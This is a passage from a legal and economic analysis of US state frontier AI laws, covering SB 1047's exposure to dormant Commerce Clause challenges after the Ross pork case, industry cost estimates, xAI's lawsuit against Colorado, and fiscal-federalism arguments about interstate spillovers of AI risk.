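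The state laws are similar now, but they could also diverge. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules, and three attorneys general will decide which cases to bring. Officials in New York and Illinois must regularly report on whether their laws need updating. The same wording could come to require different things in the two states. The patchwork argument is stronger as a warning about this gradual divergence than as a description of the laws in 2026.

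### The age-verification example

Schruers's clearest example of clashing rules at a panel in December 2026 came from outside frontier AI. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Schruers pointed to online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal information they might need to do it. If one state required companies to keep proof of a user's age and another required them to delete it, a company using one procedure nationwide would break one of the laws.

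A company could often escape even the conflict Schruers described by applying each state's rule to that state's users. A conflict between two states over training would be worse, because a rule about records concerns one person at a time, whereas a rule about how to train a model affects everyone who uses it. For example, one state might require developers to publish the full results of weapons tests while another prohibited it on security grounds. The three frontier laws contain no such conflict, and New York's lets developers redact whatever they must to comply with any federal or state law.

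A single federal law that required companies both to verify age and to protect privacy would create the same tension, so this part of the problem comes from the content of the rules and would remain under federal regulation. Schruers himself said that preemption was not an end in itself, and that the question was "do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" The frontier laws come fairly close to that standard, although his members also have to deal with many other kinds of AI law.

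### What the numbers measure

Most of the published figures on the cost of state AI laws come from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in November 2025 CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced that year and 131 enacted. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted around 100 laws across 38 states.

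Very few of the 131 laws in Wagener's count concerned frontier developers. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only California and New York as having imposed transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers before Illinois did in 2026. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after Wagener published his count, so California's SB 53 was probably the only such law among the 131. The others covered matters such as deepfakes, ownership and risk management. MultiState also notes that bills on algorithmic discrimination, which applied to any organisation using AI tools, proliferated in 2025. An employer with offices in ten states might have good reason to worry about those bills, but they have little bearing on whether states should regulate the handful of companies that train frontier models.

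The same analysis estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion from 2026 to 2035. About $39 billion of this would come from cheaper procurement, on the assumption that competition forces contractors to lower their prices as their costs fall. CCIA attributes the other $561 billion to extra tax revenue, reasoning that without state rules businesses would adopt AI faster, which would raise productivity and enlarge the economy. More than nine-tenths of the estimate therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much growth faster adoption would bring.

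Those assumptions can greatly affect the total. In another CCIA paper, Wagener put the benefit at no more than $269 billion, with $65 billion from procurement and up to $204 billion from taxes. The tax figure in the $600 billion version is nearly three times as large. Economists and lawyers also dispute whether state rules slow adoption at all. At the 2025 House hearing, a law professor from Washington University argued that regulation helps innovation by building the trust consumers need before they adopt a new technology.

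CCIA's estimate measures gains to the federal budget from overriding state AI laws in general, so even if it were right, it would not be the cost of a patchwork of frontier laws. Its total is the sum of two parts, with no separate deduction for harm that the state laws might prevent. The estimate depends mainly on AI adoption by ordinary businesses, and SB 53 and its successors impose no duties on those businesses.

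There seems to be no independent estimate of what the three frontier laws cost developers. *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay published by the New York State Senate, argues that critics of state regulation do not try to estimate the costs and calls them trivial for trillion-dollar companies, but it gives no figure either. A useful estimate would measure the extra cost of each new law for a company that already complies with the others. After California's law, New York's would mostly add filings, fees and faster incident reports. Illinois's would add an audit, which is probably the most expensive item.

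The essay also questions the claim that this spending adds no safety. Opponents of state laws compare them with a single coherent federal law, but the essay argues that the realistic alternative is almost no lasting federal law on AI. SB 1047 faced the same situation in 2024. If an equivalent federal statute existed, a second filing in Illinois would be close to pure waste. Without a federal statute, a state law that requires developers to report dangerous incidents adds some safety, and so does the Illinois audit if auditors can tell when a company has departed from its framework.

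Schruers also argued that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most, and that some might withdraw from difficult states. This is plausible for laws that apply to everyone who uses AI, but it mostly fails for frontier laws, because frameworks, audits and disclosure statements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A smaller developer that trains a model above the computing threshold still has to publish a basic transparency report and report critical incidents. SB 1047 had no revenue threshold, so a start-up that trained a covered model would have had the same duties as Google, and would have had them in several states if others had copied the bill.

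## Whether the dormant Commerce Clause would have barred SB 1047

A company that objects to differing state rules can lobby against them or ask a court to strike one down. The usual constitutional ground for such a challenge is the dormant Commerce Clause. No court considered SB 1047 because Newsom vetoed it, so any answer depends on applying earlier decisions to its text. A challenge would probably have started in a federal court in California, where judges must follow the Supreme Court and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

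The dormant Commerce Clause doctrine grew out of trade disputes among the early states. Before the Constitution, Rhode Island taxed imported New England rum and Connecticut taxed goods from the rest of the country. The Constitution gave Congress the power to stop this, and the Supreme Court later held that judges could strike down some state laws even if Congress had done nothing. Challengers make one or more of three arguments: that a law discriminates against out-of-state businesses, that it controls commerce wholly outside the state (extraterritoriality), or that its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits (Pike balancing).

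### What the pork case changed

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (Barnett and Blackman 2023) reprints most of the opinions in the Supreme Court case that now governs dormant Commerce Clause challenges. In 2018 about 63 percent of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in California of pork from breeding pigs that had no room to lie down or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. Two farm groups sued and lost by five votes to four. They had estimated that the law would raise costs on the farm by 9.2 percent and that producers would need $290 million to $348 million of new capital.

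Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the Court, placed the rule against discrimination at the "very core" of the doctrine. In *Baldwin v. G.A.F. Seelig* (1935), a typical violation, New York kept out milk from other states unless the farmers had received the minimum price that New York guaranteed its own, which wiped out any advantage they had from lower costs. The pork producers conceded that Proposition 12 imposed the same burdens on Californian farmers as on everyone else, so they had to rely on the other two arguments.

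In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the challengers claimed that earlier cases had created an "almost per se" rule against any state law whose practical effect is to control commerce in other states. All nine justices rejected this claim. Gorsuch read the earlier cases, which concerned milk, liquor and beer prices, as cases about protectionism. He added that nearly every state law has some effect in other states, so the proposed rule would threaten laws that everyone accepts.

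The Court did leave room for a narrower claim. In *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), four justices had objected to an Illinois takeover law that directly regulated share sales outside Illinois between people with no connection to the state. Gorsuch's first footnote distinguished *Edgar* on those facts and noted a scholarly view that the case was less about commerce than about the territorial limits of state authority, which follow from the equality of the states. The footnote does not announce a rule, but lawyers challenging state laws often cite it because it suggests that a state still cannot directly regulate transactions made elsewhere between people with no connection to it.

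Pike balancing takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, which would have forced the company to build a $200,000 packing plant it did not need. The Court struck down the order because the burden was "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefit. In *Ross*, the justices divided over this test in an unusual way, with different groups joining different parts of the opinions.

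| Question in *Ross* | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can judges weigh economic burdens against benefits of a different kind? | Roberts, Alito, Sotomayor, Kagan, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden on interstate commerce? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Barrett, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |

The producers lost even though a majority of the justices agreed with them on each question. Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw a substantial burden but thought that a judge could not weigh moral objections to cruelty against financial costs. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan thought judges could do so but saw no substantial burden. Pike balancing therefore survives, and the same nine justices could rule differently on a law with another mix of burdens and benefits.

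### Laws that reached too far

The Ninth Circuit had already struck down part of a California law for regulating sales in other states. The law required sellers of fine art to pay the artist a 5 percent royalty if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies* (2015), the court gave the example of a Californian with a second home in New York who buys a sculpture there from a North Dakota artist and later sells it to a friend in New York. She would owe the royalty even if the sculpture had never been in California. The court struck down the residency provision but kept the rule for sales in California.

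Three years later, in *Daniels Sharpsmart v. Smith*, the same court stopped California officials from penalising a company that had shipped Californian medical waste to other states and disposed of it there by methods California did not allow. Although the waste came from California and the company did business there, the judges found that the officials had probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause because the disposal took place in other states.

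Two other appeals courts have applied similar reasoning to drug prices. Maryland barred generic drug makers from imposing "unconscionable" price increases on drugs available in the state. Most manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside Maryland, so the Fourth Circuit held in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Frosh* (2018) that the law set prices for other states' transactions. The Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against a comparable Minnesota law in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* (2025). The Minnesota decision matters more here because it came after *Ross* and shows that a federal appeals court still considers this kind of claim open.

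It is less clear how much of *Sam Francis* and *Sharpsmart* remains good law. Both relied on the alcohol-price cases that Gorsuch later reinterpreted as cases about protectionism, and neither the art law nor the waste rules protected Californian businesses. But both cases involved a state directly regulating an act in another state, the situation the *Ross* footnote set apart. A trial judge in California in 2025 would probably have treated both decisions as binding on that narrower point.

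### Which developers California could have reached

SB 1047 did not discriminate against out-of-state developers. It applied the same thresholds and duties to every developer, and much of the cost would have fallen on California's own AI industry. Lofgren had worried that the bill would lead companies to leave the state, which is the opposite of the protectionism that courts look for.

Whether SB 1047 regulated conduct outside California would have been a harder question, and the answer would have depended on the company. Most frontier developers would have had a weak objection because they were based in California. In a complaint against a Colorado law, Elon Musk's AI company xAI (2026) listed the headquarters of the major developers that sell to businesses, placing itself, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in California. xAI used the list to show that Colorado was regulating out-of-state companies,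 but the same list would have helped California defend SB 1047. The computers that train a model may be in Texas or Tennessee, but the employees who write the safety protocol, choose the tests and approve the release mostly work at headquarters, and a state can regulate what a company does within its borders.

Proposition 12 governs how farmers in other states raise animals if they want to sell the meat in California, and the Supreme Court allowed it. A developer based outside California that sold its model to Californians would have been in much the same position as those farmers, so California could have argued that SB 1047 likewise set conditions on how companies made a product for its market.

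Proposition 12 prohibits sales in California, so an Iowa farmer who sells only in Illinois can ignore it, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden release of a dangerous model without saying where. Even on Wiener's reading, which tied the duties to doing business in California, a company can do business in the state without offering its model there. A Texas firm might sell accounting software in Los Angeles and also train a large model that it licenses only to customers in Texas. If SB 1047 covered that model, California's only connection with it would be the company, just as its only connection with the sales in *Sam Francis* was the seller.

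The duties that applied before training raise the same problem, even for developers that hoped to sell in California. A company had to have its protocol and shutdown capability in place when training began. A company that trained a model in Texas without them could have broken Californian law even if the training run failed or the company kept the model for internal use outside California. By contrast, a farmer who mistreats pigs in Iowa breaks no Californian law until someone sells the pork in California.

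The rules for computing clusters were probably the part of the bill most vulnerable to challenge. The duty to identify large customers had no territorial limit either. Read literally, it would have covered a data centre in Virginia renting machines to a customer in Ohio, even if neither had any link to California. That is very close to the facts Gorsuch described in the footnote.

A court could have avoided much of the dormant Commerce Clause problem by reading the bill narrowly. California's courts presume that the legislature does not mean to regulate events outside the state unless it clearly says so, and the state's Supreme Court applied that presumption in *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011). A judge might therefore have read SB 1047 as covering only companies and models with a real presence in California. But a developer might also have used the presumption to argue that the bill did not cover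 training in Texas at all. If a narrow reading did not resolve the problem, a judge could have struck down particular applications of the bill and left the rest in force, as the Ninth Circuit did with California's art resale royalty law.

Limiting SB 1047 to models that companies developed, deployed or operated at least partly in California would have removed most of the dormant Commerce Clause risk. California could then have relied on *Ross* for nearly every developer that mattered. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included an equivalent limit for New York.

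### Burden and benefit

A narrower reading would not have answered the Pike claim, since a company can have a strong connection with California and still argue that the law burdens the national market too much. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for start-ups, have made versions of this argument. They see frontier models as products of a single national market, in which a developer that must satisfy California has to change the one model it sells to everyone. They argue that customers in the other 49 states therefore bear the delay and expense of a rule they had no vote on, while Californians get protection against a catastrophe that may never happen.

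The best reason to think *Ross* might not control the case is the claim that a model cannot be divided by state. Four justices found no substantial burden in *Ross* partly because farmers could give all their pigs more space, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling in the state. A developer has no equivalent of the separate supply, since it would have to train a second model for over $100 million.

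A frontier model differs less from pork than it first appears, though, because the pork producers also said that they could not divide their product. The cuts from one hog go to buyers in several states, so the whole animal must comply with California's rules. In 2023, Chief Justice John Roberts accepted this as a plausible allegation, joined by Justices Alito, Kavanaugh and Jackson, and Justice Barrett also thought the burden substantial. A developer could have made the same argument with stronger facts.

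The cost of complying with SB 1047 would not have grown with sales. A farmer who converts to larger pens pays more for every pig, including those sold outside California. A developer writes one protocol and runs one set of tests per model, however many states it sells in. If SB 1047 had raised the cost of a $100 million model by the 9.2 percent that pork producers claimed, the increase would have been $9.2 million, spread over a national or global customer base. Nobody has shown that the actual increase would have been higher or lower.

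A challenger would therefore have done better to plead harm to the market than compliance costs. Roberts drew this distinction in *Ross*, where he wrote that courts must consider a law's wider consequences as well as each firm's compliance costs. The obvious example for SB 1047 was that Meta might stop publishing model weights for fear of liability in California, which would have cut off access for researchers and start-ups in every state. Lofgren and the business groups had predicted something similar, but it would have been hard to prove before the law took effect.

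Courts are stricter about state rules for transport. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards and Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck crossing between them would have had to change its equipment on the way. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule even though its purpose was safety. Gorsuch wrote in *Ross* that "Pigs are not trucks or trains," so such decisions did not help the pork producers.

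In its Colorado complaint, xAI compared AI systems to the internet, railways and highways, and cited *ACLU v. Johnson* (1999), in which the Tenth Circuit struck down a New Mexico law on online material harmful to minors. The comparison has some force, since people reach most models over the internet and other businesses build on them. But the truck mudguard case depended on an actual conflict between two states' rules. In 2024 no other state had a frontier law that SB 1047 could conflict with, and the laws that three states have passed since then are compatible on nearly every point.

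The 1990s internet cases also rested on the assumption that a website could not tell where its readers were, so one state's rule would necessarily bind everyone. That is no longer true. Law professors Jack Goldsmith and Eugene Volokh argued in the *Texas Law Review* in 2023 that companies can now locate users cheaply and apply a state's rules only to people in that state. The Ninth Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Greater Los Angeles Agency on Deafness v. CNN* (2014), noting that CNN could add captions for visitors from California and leave its site unchanged for everyone else.

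This scholarship helps state AI laws in general more than it would have helped SB 1047. A developer can have its chatbot show a warning only to Californians or refuse a request only from them, but it cannot train the model carefully for only one state. Location data would have made it easier for a developer to withdraw from California by blocking users there and selling the model elsewhere. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor and Kagan counted withdrawal as a real choice for pork producers. A court might hesitate to call it a real choice for a company with its headquarters and most of its engineers in San Francisco, particularly since the text of SB 1047 did not exempt a developer that kept its model out of California.

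A court would weigh the burden on interstate commerce against only the bill's local benefits. About 39 million of the country's 340 million people live in California, roughly 11.5 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that SB 1047 would have lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point, and that the damage would have fallen evenly across the population. The expected benefit would be $100 million a year for the country and about $12 million for California. If five developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, the bill would easily pass if the court counted the national benefit, but its cost would be about four times the benefit to California.

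Courts do not do this arithmetic in practice, and several features of the test favour the state. A law fails only if its burden is *clearly* excessive relative to its "putative" benefits, meaning those the legislature could reasonably expect. Judges usually defer to legislatures on safety. Some of the compliance cost would also have fallen on Californian firms and their shareholders, and it is doubtful whether all of that counts as a burden on interstate commerce. Still, the legislature justified the bill largely by the scale of the possible disaster, and most of the harm would fall outside California.

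In *Ross*, Justice Barrett found a substantial burden on interstate commerce but refused to weigh the pork producers' costs against the law's benefits because those benefits were moral. The benefits of SB 1047 were fewer deaths and less property damage, which courts regularly value in accident cases. If she had found these comparable with compliance costs, and had again found a substantial burden, there could have been five votes to let a challenge proceed. The challenger would not yet have won, because Roberts and the justices who joined him in *Ross* wanted only to send the case back for a lower court to do the weighing. An AI company would then have had to produce evidence of costs that nobody had measured.

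A court could reasonably have gone either way on whether the challenge survived an early motion to dismiss, whether blocking Californian users counted as a real alternative, and whether duties that began with training directly regulated out-of-state conduct. A judge would have been much less likely to strike down the whole bill, because SB 1047 had too many plainly valid applications, such as to companies that trained and sold models from offices in California, and because in *Ross* the Supreme Court told producers who want a single national rule to ask Congress for one. If the state had lost, the court would more likely have removed the cluster rules for out-of-state operators and any application to models not offered in California.

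### Suits against state AI laws

The first real test of these arguments against an AI statute began on 9 April 2026, when xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, over the state's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205. The act would have required developers of "high-risk" systems, which help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The complaint made six claims under the First Amendment, the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses and the Commerce Clause, including one on extraterritoriality and another on Pike balancing.

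The territorial count depends on the Colorado law's definition of a consumer as "an individual who is a Colorado resident", wherever that person is. xAI gave the example of a healthcare company with no offices in Colorado that uses Grok, xAI's model. If a Coloradan visited one of the company's clinics in another state, and a doctor there used Grok in a decision about the patient, xAI could be liable under Colorado law. The example is a good one and closely resembles the New York sculpture sale in *Sam Francis*.

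xAI overstated its authority, however. It cited the *Ross* footnote for the proposition that laws directly regulating out-of-state transactions by people with no connection to the state are unconstitutional, but those words were Gorsuch's description of the law in *Edgar*. They also fit xAI badly. Colorado's law applied only to developers doing business in the state, so xAI did have a connection with it. The company would have to persuade the court that the connection must be with the transaction.

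In the Pike count, xAI said that it would have to alter Grok for the whole country and perhaps retrain it, while the benefit to Colorado was speculative. It noted that the legislature had made no findings about discrimination by AI systems, that federal and state civil rights laws already addressed such discrimination, and that Weiser himself had called the bill "really problematic". California could have answered these last three points more easily in defending SB 1047. Its legislature had made findings on public safety, no federal statute served the same purpose, and no one in the attorney general's office had criticized Wiener's bill in that way. The claim about having to alter a model for the whole country would have applied to SB 1047 too.

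The Justice Department, which has a task force for challenging state AI laws, joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit state power over AI. The department argued under the Equal Protection Clause that the law pushed companies to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results. It did not argue that Colorado had interfered with interstate commerce. The reason may be partly procedural, since the judge let the department join under a 1964 statute that gives it a right to enter equal protection cases.

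No judge has ruled on any of this. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, which reproduces the court's docket, a magistrate judge on 27 April granted the parties' request for a pause. The order, which was broad for a case at that stage, bars Weiser from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement from the same legislative session, over violations that occur up to 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI need not file that request until 28 days after the state finishes writing its rules.

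Colorado then replaced the law with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes the bill as having broad bipartisan support. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law drops regulation of "high-risk" systems in favour of disclosure, documentation and consumer rights where automated tools materially influence important decisions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it. The docket showed no injunction motion by mid-November, and the only entry since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. Lawmakers had been trying to revise the 2024 law since its passage, so the repeal is weak evidence that the Commerce Clause claims were sound.

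xAI has sued over two other state AI laws, with little success so far. In December 2025 it challenged California's AB 2013, which makes developers disclose information about their training data. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that the trial court refused an injunction and that xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. California has since urged that court to affirm, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. In July 2026 xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on tools that make fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only First Amendment theories in that case. The judge denied an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed.

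The federal government invoked the Commerce Clause in suing New York over its Climate Change Superfund Act, which charges fossil fuel companies for past emissions. Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026) lists Commerce Clause and due process claims beside the argument that federal law preempts the act. The government won in September 2026, but Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate Change Superfund Act Issued* explains that Judge P. Kevin Castel decided the case on the Clean Air Act and the federal power over foreign affairs, and dismissed the other claims without deciding them. New York has appealed. A suit over frontier AI would have no counterpart to the Clean Air Act, so the Justice Department would need the Commerce Clause much more than it did against New York.

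No reported suit had challenged SB 53 or the RAISE Act by December 2026. Challengers to the RAISE Act may be waiting for it to take effect in January 2027, but SB 53 has been in force for almost a year. Both laws consist mostly of publishing and reporting duties, which a developer can meet without retraining or withholding a model, so a challenger would have much less burden to plead under Pike. A company challenging either law would probably do better with the argument xAI made against Colorado's disclosure rules, that a state may not compel a developer to describe its products in terms it rejects.

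## Costs and harms that cross state lines

A judge applying the dormant Commerce Clause weighs a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its benefits to that state alone. Economists have long studied the mismatch behind that test, in which a government that receives only part of a rule's benefit, or bears only part of its cost, may choose well for its own residents but badly for the country. Most of the harm SB 1047 was meant to prevent would have fallen outside California, and so would some of the cost of preventing it. Both are spillovers, meaning effects of one state's rule on people in other states.

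### Matching governments to tasks

Fiscal federalism is the branch of economics that studies how to divide public tasks among levels of government. Its best-known result is the decentralization theorem, which the economist Wallace Oates set out in a 1972 book. Suppose a public service benefits only the people of the area that provides it, and local governments can provide it as cheaply as the national government. Oates showed that letting each area choose its own level is then at least as good as imposing any single level on the whole country. Areas differ in what they want and in what the service costs them, so a uniform level suits only some of them.

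*A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism* (Oates 2001) describes a study of the federal limit on certain radioactive contaminants in drinking water. Treating water costs far more per household in a small system than in a large one. The study estimated that the limit left households on the smallest systems worse off by $650 or more a year and that only the largest systems gained.

The theorem depends on the benefits staying where they are produced. *The Principle of "Fiscal Equivalence"* (Olson, 1969) named the general condition. As Feld explains in *Fiscal Federalism and Political Decision Structures*, the people who benefit from a service, pay for it and decide on it should be the same group. *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* (Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart, 2024) gives the example of people who visit parks in a neighboring town. Voters there pay for the parks but ignore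 the visitors' enjoyment, so they build too few. The standard remedy is a matching grant, in which the central government pays part of the cost of each extra park. The central government's share should rise with the share of the benefit that goes to outsiders.

Critics have objected that Oates biased the comparison towards local government by assuming that a central government must treat every area alike. In 2003 Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate dropped that assumption and, as Agrawal and colleagues explain, modelled a national legislature that could give two areas different levels of service. In one version, a representative picked at random decides for both areas. If the service has no spillovers, the other area gets nothing. If the benefits spread perfectly, the representative has no reason to favour their own area and gives both the same. The weakness of central government in this model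 is favouritism rather than uniformity, but Besley and Coate reached much the same conclusion as Oates, that local government should handle a task when spillovers are weak and central government should handle it when they are strong.

### From public spending to regulation

Economists developed these ideas for services that governments buy with taxes, whereas SB 1047 would mostly have made private companies spend money. The reasoning still applies because a safety rule protects everyone in an area, including people who contribute nothing, and somebody pays for it through prices, wages or profits. Oates (2002), in *Assignment of Responsibilities and Fiscal Federalism*, wrote that the division of tasks covers "regulatory prerogatives as well". His guideline was to use the lowest level of government whose territory includes both the benefits and the costs.

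In his 2001 paper, Oates applied the guideline to pollution according to where the damage falls. The quality of a town's drinking water depends mostly on what happens in the town, so the town can set its own standard. Smoke and river pollution also harm neighbouring places, so a state left to itself will allow too much of them. A uniform national standard is not ideal either, because the damage depends on where the source is. A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is released, and no state controls its own climate, so a higher level of government has to set the limit on greenhouse gases. At the time, Oates could think of only two important problems of this kind, climate change and the loss of the ozone layer.

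The dangers SB 1047 addressed are close to the greenhouse case. If a model gave a terrorist expert help with a biological weapon, the outbreak could start in any state, regardless of where the developer is based. Californians' safety therefore depends on the care taken by every developer whose models criminals can use. Some of the bill's critical harms would be more local, such as an attack on one city's water supply, but the developer could still be anywhere.

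This removes most of the advantage of local choice. Towns can treat their water to different standards, but a developer trains one set of weights for everyone, so Texans cannot choose a less carefully trained version than Californians. The theorem better supports state rules on how local hospitals, schools or police use AI, where the effects are more local.

Regulation also carries a risk of overuse that state spending usually doesn't. When a state builds a park from its own taxes, its residents bear nearly all the cost, but some of the benefits go to people in other states, so the state tends to build too little. With regulation, some of the cost can also fall on people in other states, because a company can recover it from customers there. A state that exports enough of the cost may regulate too much.

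### A worked example

Suppose a rule costs the country C each year and prevents expected harm worth H, which is the damage from an accident multiplied by its probability. The country gains if H is greater than C. Californians bear a share c of the cost and receive a share h of the protection. If their legislature counts only effects on Californians, it passes the rule when hH is greater than cC, or equivalently when H/C is greater than c/h. Its choice is certain to match the country's interest only if c equals h.

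If harm would fall evenly across the US population, h is about 0.115, which is California's share of that population. The values of c in the table are illustrative because nobody has measured the actual value.

| Californians' share of the cost (c) | California passes the rule if H is more than | Result for the country |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.3 times C | Too little regulation |
| 0.115 | C | The right choice |
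| 0.05 | 0.43 times C | Too much regulation |

A rule that costs $50 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm would leave the country $50 million better off. But if half the cost fell on Californians, they would pay $25 million for protection worth $11.5 million to them, and a legislature that counted only their costs and benefits would reject the rule. If the rule prevented only $30 million of harm, the country would lose $20 million by adopting it. But if Californians bore just 5 percent of the cost, they would pay $2.5 million for protection worth about $3.5 million to them, and the same legislature would pass it.

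The two mistakes can differ greatly in size. With c at 0.5, California could turn down a rule that would have brought the country a net gain of as much as $167 million a year. A bad rule can lose the country at most its whole cost, here $50 million. If C is right, this seems a reason to worry more about states that regulate too little than states that regulate too much. But C has to include delays to useful products and research that never gets done, which are much harder to measure than auditors' fees and could be much larger.

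A federal grant could in principle correct the first mistake, as grants do for parks. With c at 0.5, a payment covering 38.5 percent of the rule's total cost would reduce Californians' share to 11.5 percent, ignoring the federal taxes they pay towards it. But Congress could more easily write the law itself, since the payment would have to reach whoever bore the cost, which in practice might mean subsidising AI companies and their investors to obey a safety law.

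### Who would have paid

Most of the companies SB 1047 was aimed at are in the San Francisco Bay Area, which suggests a large value for c. But these companies may pass the cost on to others. If they raise prices, their customers pay. If they cannot, their owners earn less, and pension funds and other investors all over the country own shares in Google and Meta. Staff, who mostly live in California, may also lose some pay or some of the value of their own shares.

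An example with invented figures shows how much this can change the result. Suppose American users bore 60 percent of the cost, shareholders 30 percent and staff 10 percent, and that Californians made up 11.5 percent of the users, 20 percent of the shareholders by value and 80 percent of the staff. Then c would be about 0.21, and California would pass a rule only if it prevented harm worth more than 1.8 times its cost. California would still regulate too little, but its choice would be much closer to the right one than in the first row of the table. If users bore the whole cost, and Californians used AI no more than other Americans, c would be 0.115 and California would pass any rule that prevented harm worth more than its cost.

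Getting down to 0.05 is harder, because Californians would have to use these products less than other Americans do, or own less of the companies, and neither seems likely. On money alone, then, California probably had a mild bias towards regulating too little. The calculation is less reliable for costs that do not appear in any budget, such as the loss to researchers and start-ups if Meta had stopped publishing model weights. Nobody knows how much of that loss would have fallen on Californians.

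In any case, legislators do not add up costs this way. In 2024 the trade groups and members of Congress who opposed the bill warned Newsom at length about damage to California's economy, while hardly anyone had a reason to lobby for a customer in Ohio who might pay slightly more. This imbalance would have made California's share of the cost look larger than it was.

Concern for people elsewhere works in the other direction. Agrawal and colleagues cite Mark Pauly's argument that voters may care only about poor people in their own state, which would make redistribution a proper task for states. Voters' concern about a pandemic or a large cyberattack might well extend to other states. If California's legislature counted the benefits to all Americans but only the costs to Californians, it would pass a rule whenever H exceeded cC. With c at 0.21, it could pass a rule that prevents harm worth only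 about a fifth of its cost. This is a real possibility, because supporters of SB 1047 justified it partly by the scale of a possible national disaster. To avoid this error, a legislature that counted national benefits would have had to count national costs too.

### Competition between states

Economists have also asked whether states weaken their rules to attract business, a process known as a race to the bottom. Developers' threats to leave California are part of the argument about its concentration of AI companies, but the general evidence helps show whether a state is likely to regulate too little or too much.

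Economic theory does not settle whether competition between states weakens their standards. In a 1988 model by Oates and Robert Schwab, competition led states to choose the right standards. The model assumed that states were too small to affect the national market and could tax companies and residents separately for the services each used. Other economists dropped one or the other of these assumptions and found that states chose standards that were too lax, because each feared losing investment to its neighbours.

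Oates found little sign of a race to the bottom in the American record on pollution. Cities such as Pittsburgh, Chicago and St. Louis cleaned up their smoke before the federal government set national air standards in 1970. Studies of the 1980s, when the Reagan administration returned some environmental work to the states, found no general decline in air quality or in spending on pollution control. Another study, covering 1977 to 1994, found that states spent more when their neighbours became stricter but did not respond when their neighbours were lax.

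Companies do react to differences in rules, however. One study Oates cites estimated that polluting industries opened 26 to 45 percent more plants in areas that met the federal air standards, where regulation was lighter, than in areas that did not. In a survey of officials in state environmental agencies, 88 percent said worries about industry moving affected decisions in their state. States did feel pressure, then, but it does not seem to have lowered their standards.

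Endangered species are a closer parallel to frontier AI than clean air is, because people everywhere value their survival, while the voters who pay for clean air also breathe it. Oates reports a study which found that states spent less, relative to the federal government, on species that needed large areas of land or stood in the way of development. That looks like free-riding, where a state leaves others to pay for something that benefits everyone. A state that hosted frontier developers would be tempted to do the same.

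The few laws passed since 2025 are consistent with this. New York and Illinois have fewer frontier developers than California, so their residents would bear a smaller share of the cost, mainly as users. Both states set a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's, and Illinois added yearly audits. A simpler explanation may be that legislatures often add to laws they copy. New York also dropped its own stricter design to bring its act closer to California's.

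### Models that come back over the internet

Lofgren and Eshoo argued in their letter to the Assembly's speaker that California could restrict the open release of modified versions of powerful models, but someone in another state could release them anyway, and Californians could then download them. Economists call this leakage: a rule reduces an activity in one place, but the activity continues where the rule does not apply. Lofgren and Eshoo concluded that SB 1047 would have "minimal effect" on people trying to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They thought federal controls on the physical tools needed to make such weapons would work better.

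The argument assumes that SB 1047 would have covered only releases made in California. Wiener read its duties as applying to any developer that did business in the state, wherever it trained or published its models. On that reading, Meta, which is based in California, could not have escaped by uploading weights from an office in Texas, and a company from another state could have escaped only by giving up its Californian business. For a developer with $1 billion of American revenue spread evenly by population, that would mean losing about $115 million a year to avoid compliance costs of perhaps $10 million.

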